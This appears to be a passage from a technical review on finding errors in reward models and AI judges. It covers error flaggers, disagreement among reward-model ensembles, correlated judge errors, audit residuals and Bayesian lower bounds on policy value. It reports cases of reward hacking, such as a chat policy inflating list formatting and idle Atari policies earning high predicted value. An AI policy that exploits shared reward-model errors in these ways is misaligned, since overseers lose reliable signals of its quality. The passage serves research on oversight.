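| Flagger | Flagged contexts that are hard | Labels | Contexts |
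|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 196 | 3,912 |
| Misses 20% of hard contexts | 100% | 196 | 4,890 |
| Also flags 5% of easy contexts | 46% | 936 | 10,700 |
| None, with all labels pooled | 5% | 78,240 | 78,240 |

In the running example, labels on easy prompts favour a1, so false positives bias the flagged labels as well as diluting them. Suppose the raters are honest on hard prompts and the world is −, so they prefer a1 only 40% of the time on hard prompts and 73% of the time on easy ones. With the flagger in the third row, 58% of the flagged labels favour a1, so the majority is wrong however many labels the learner collects.

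If the policy still relies on the same flagger after deployment, it keeps giving the full answer on the 20% of hard prompts that the flagger misses. In world −, this loses 0.1, ten times the target, even if the learner has identified the world correctly.

### Disagreement between reward models

Gaikwad proposes several ways to build a flagger but tests none of them. One is to train two reward models on different views of the data and flag the contexts where they disagree.

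Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already shown that disagreement between reward models is useful but limited. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each into several reward models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different pretrained models picked different answers more than half the time. This disagreement revealed errors that the accuracy scores did not, and averaging over five models improved the chosen answers.

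The average did not catch the errors that all five models shared. When the researchers trained a chat assistant against it, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. The individual models also favoured lists, so there was little disagreement between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same outcome when several language models evaluated answers to grade-school maths problems. The combined reward kept rising late in training while the share of correct answers fell.

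Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out why. Suppose J judges have errors with variance s² and average correlation ρ, and no judge has a constant offset. Then

variance of the average error = s² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), and

expected disagreement = s² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With four judges and s = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 cuts the disagreement tenfold, from 0.75 to 0.075, but increases the variance of the average error almost fourfold, from 0.25 to 0.925. The ensemble therefore looks more certain even though it is less accurate.

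They also prove that you can't detect a shared error from scores alone. If you add any quantity to the true quality of each response and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. Worlds + and − are an example. Reward models trained on enough of the same labels all assign 0.41 to the full answer on hard prompts, so they agree almost perfectly but are wrong by about 10.

Recent measurements suggest that AI judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known labels. Each model was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Averaging three judges with that correlation reduces variance only as much as averaging 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised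 the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models.

Kohli's data allow a rough test of using disagreement among judges to flag errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, and Kohli compared their majority vote with that of 100 people. The panel was wrong on 280 items. It was unanimous on 319, of which 29 were wrong. Flagging every split vote would therefore catch 90% of the panel's errors and miss those 29, but it would also flag 60% of the items the panel got right. If the judges had been independent, unanimous votes would have been right 99.99% of the time instead of 91%.

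In current practice, ensemble members are often even more alike. Melikidze and colleagues estimate uncertainty with small networks on top of one frozen language model, so no member can detect a distinction that the frozen model's features don't capture. These estimates may be good enough for choosing comparisons, but they are weak evidence that a finished policy is safe.

### Residuals on audited data

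Gaikwad also proposes comparing a preference model with held-out audit data and training a classifier to predict where the errors are large. The audit labels must be trusted, because ordinary labels on the hard prompts of the running example fit the proxy perfectly and leave no residual. A single expert grade, however, differs from the proxy by about 10 in either world. Finding enough examples is difficult, since a classifier that needs 20 hard prompts for training requires about 400 random audits.

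Trusted labels have helped panels of judges less when used to reweight the votes. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples per dataset to choose a voting rule, and ended up with the plain majority on all eight factuality datasets. Afrin and Shihab found no weighting that selected significantly better answers than the plain average. In Kohli's tests, even methods with access to all the correct answers recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Reweighting cannot remove an error that every judge makes, so trusted labels are more useful for directly correcting the final estimate.

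Trusted labels can themselves be unreliable, particularly when they come from another model. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two references with independent errors would remove this effect, but the two reward models they tried had a rank correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality.

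They also use audited pairs to derive a guarantee for the best of K answers. With 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate of the error variance was only 0.017, so the guarantee was valid but ruled nothing out. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Bayesian bounds on policy value

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, bound a policy's value without an audit. Using the logistic model, they draw many reward functions from the posterior distribution given the comparisons, rather than fitting just one. They compute the policy's value under each and take the fifth percentile as a lower bound. The reward is linear in frozen features, so they need to compute the policy's average features only once. With 66 comparisons between recordings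 of Atari games, they drew 100,000 reward functions on a laptop in about five minutes.

In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had an average predicted value of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best policy trained on the real score, even though its actual score was zero. The lower bound on predicted value correctly ranked it below the trained policy, at −1,557 compared with 31.5. This is probably because doing nothing made the game last far longer than any recording, so small uncertainties about the reward per step added up.

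The bound worked less well in Breakout. A policy that never released the ball scored zero but had a lower bound of 1.0, above that of a weak policy that did score points. The best policy scored 401 but had a lower bound of −370. Brown and colleagues then added a recording of the idle policy, ranked below the original recordings, and one of the best policy, ranked above them. These two well-chosen trusted rankings corrected both errors, changing the bounds to −13.5 for the idle policy and 289 for the best one. But the bounds can only be used to rank policies, because the researchers fixed the overall scale of the reward themselves.

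They also depend on the logistic model's assumptions. In the running example, the posterior for the hard prompts narrows around 0.41, and the lower bound for always giving the full answer approaches the proxy value of 0.97, although the true value in world − is 0.45.

A posterior that also includes the possibility of misleading raters would avoid this. With a prior probability of 10% on world −, the fifth percentile is the correct 0.45, but with a prior of 4% it is 1.45, the value in world +. The bound then depends entirely on the probability of world −, which no comparison can change but a few expert labels on hard prompts would.
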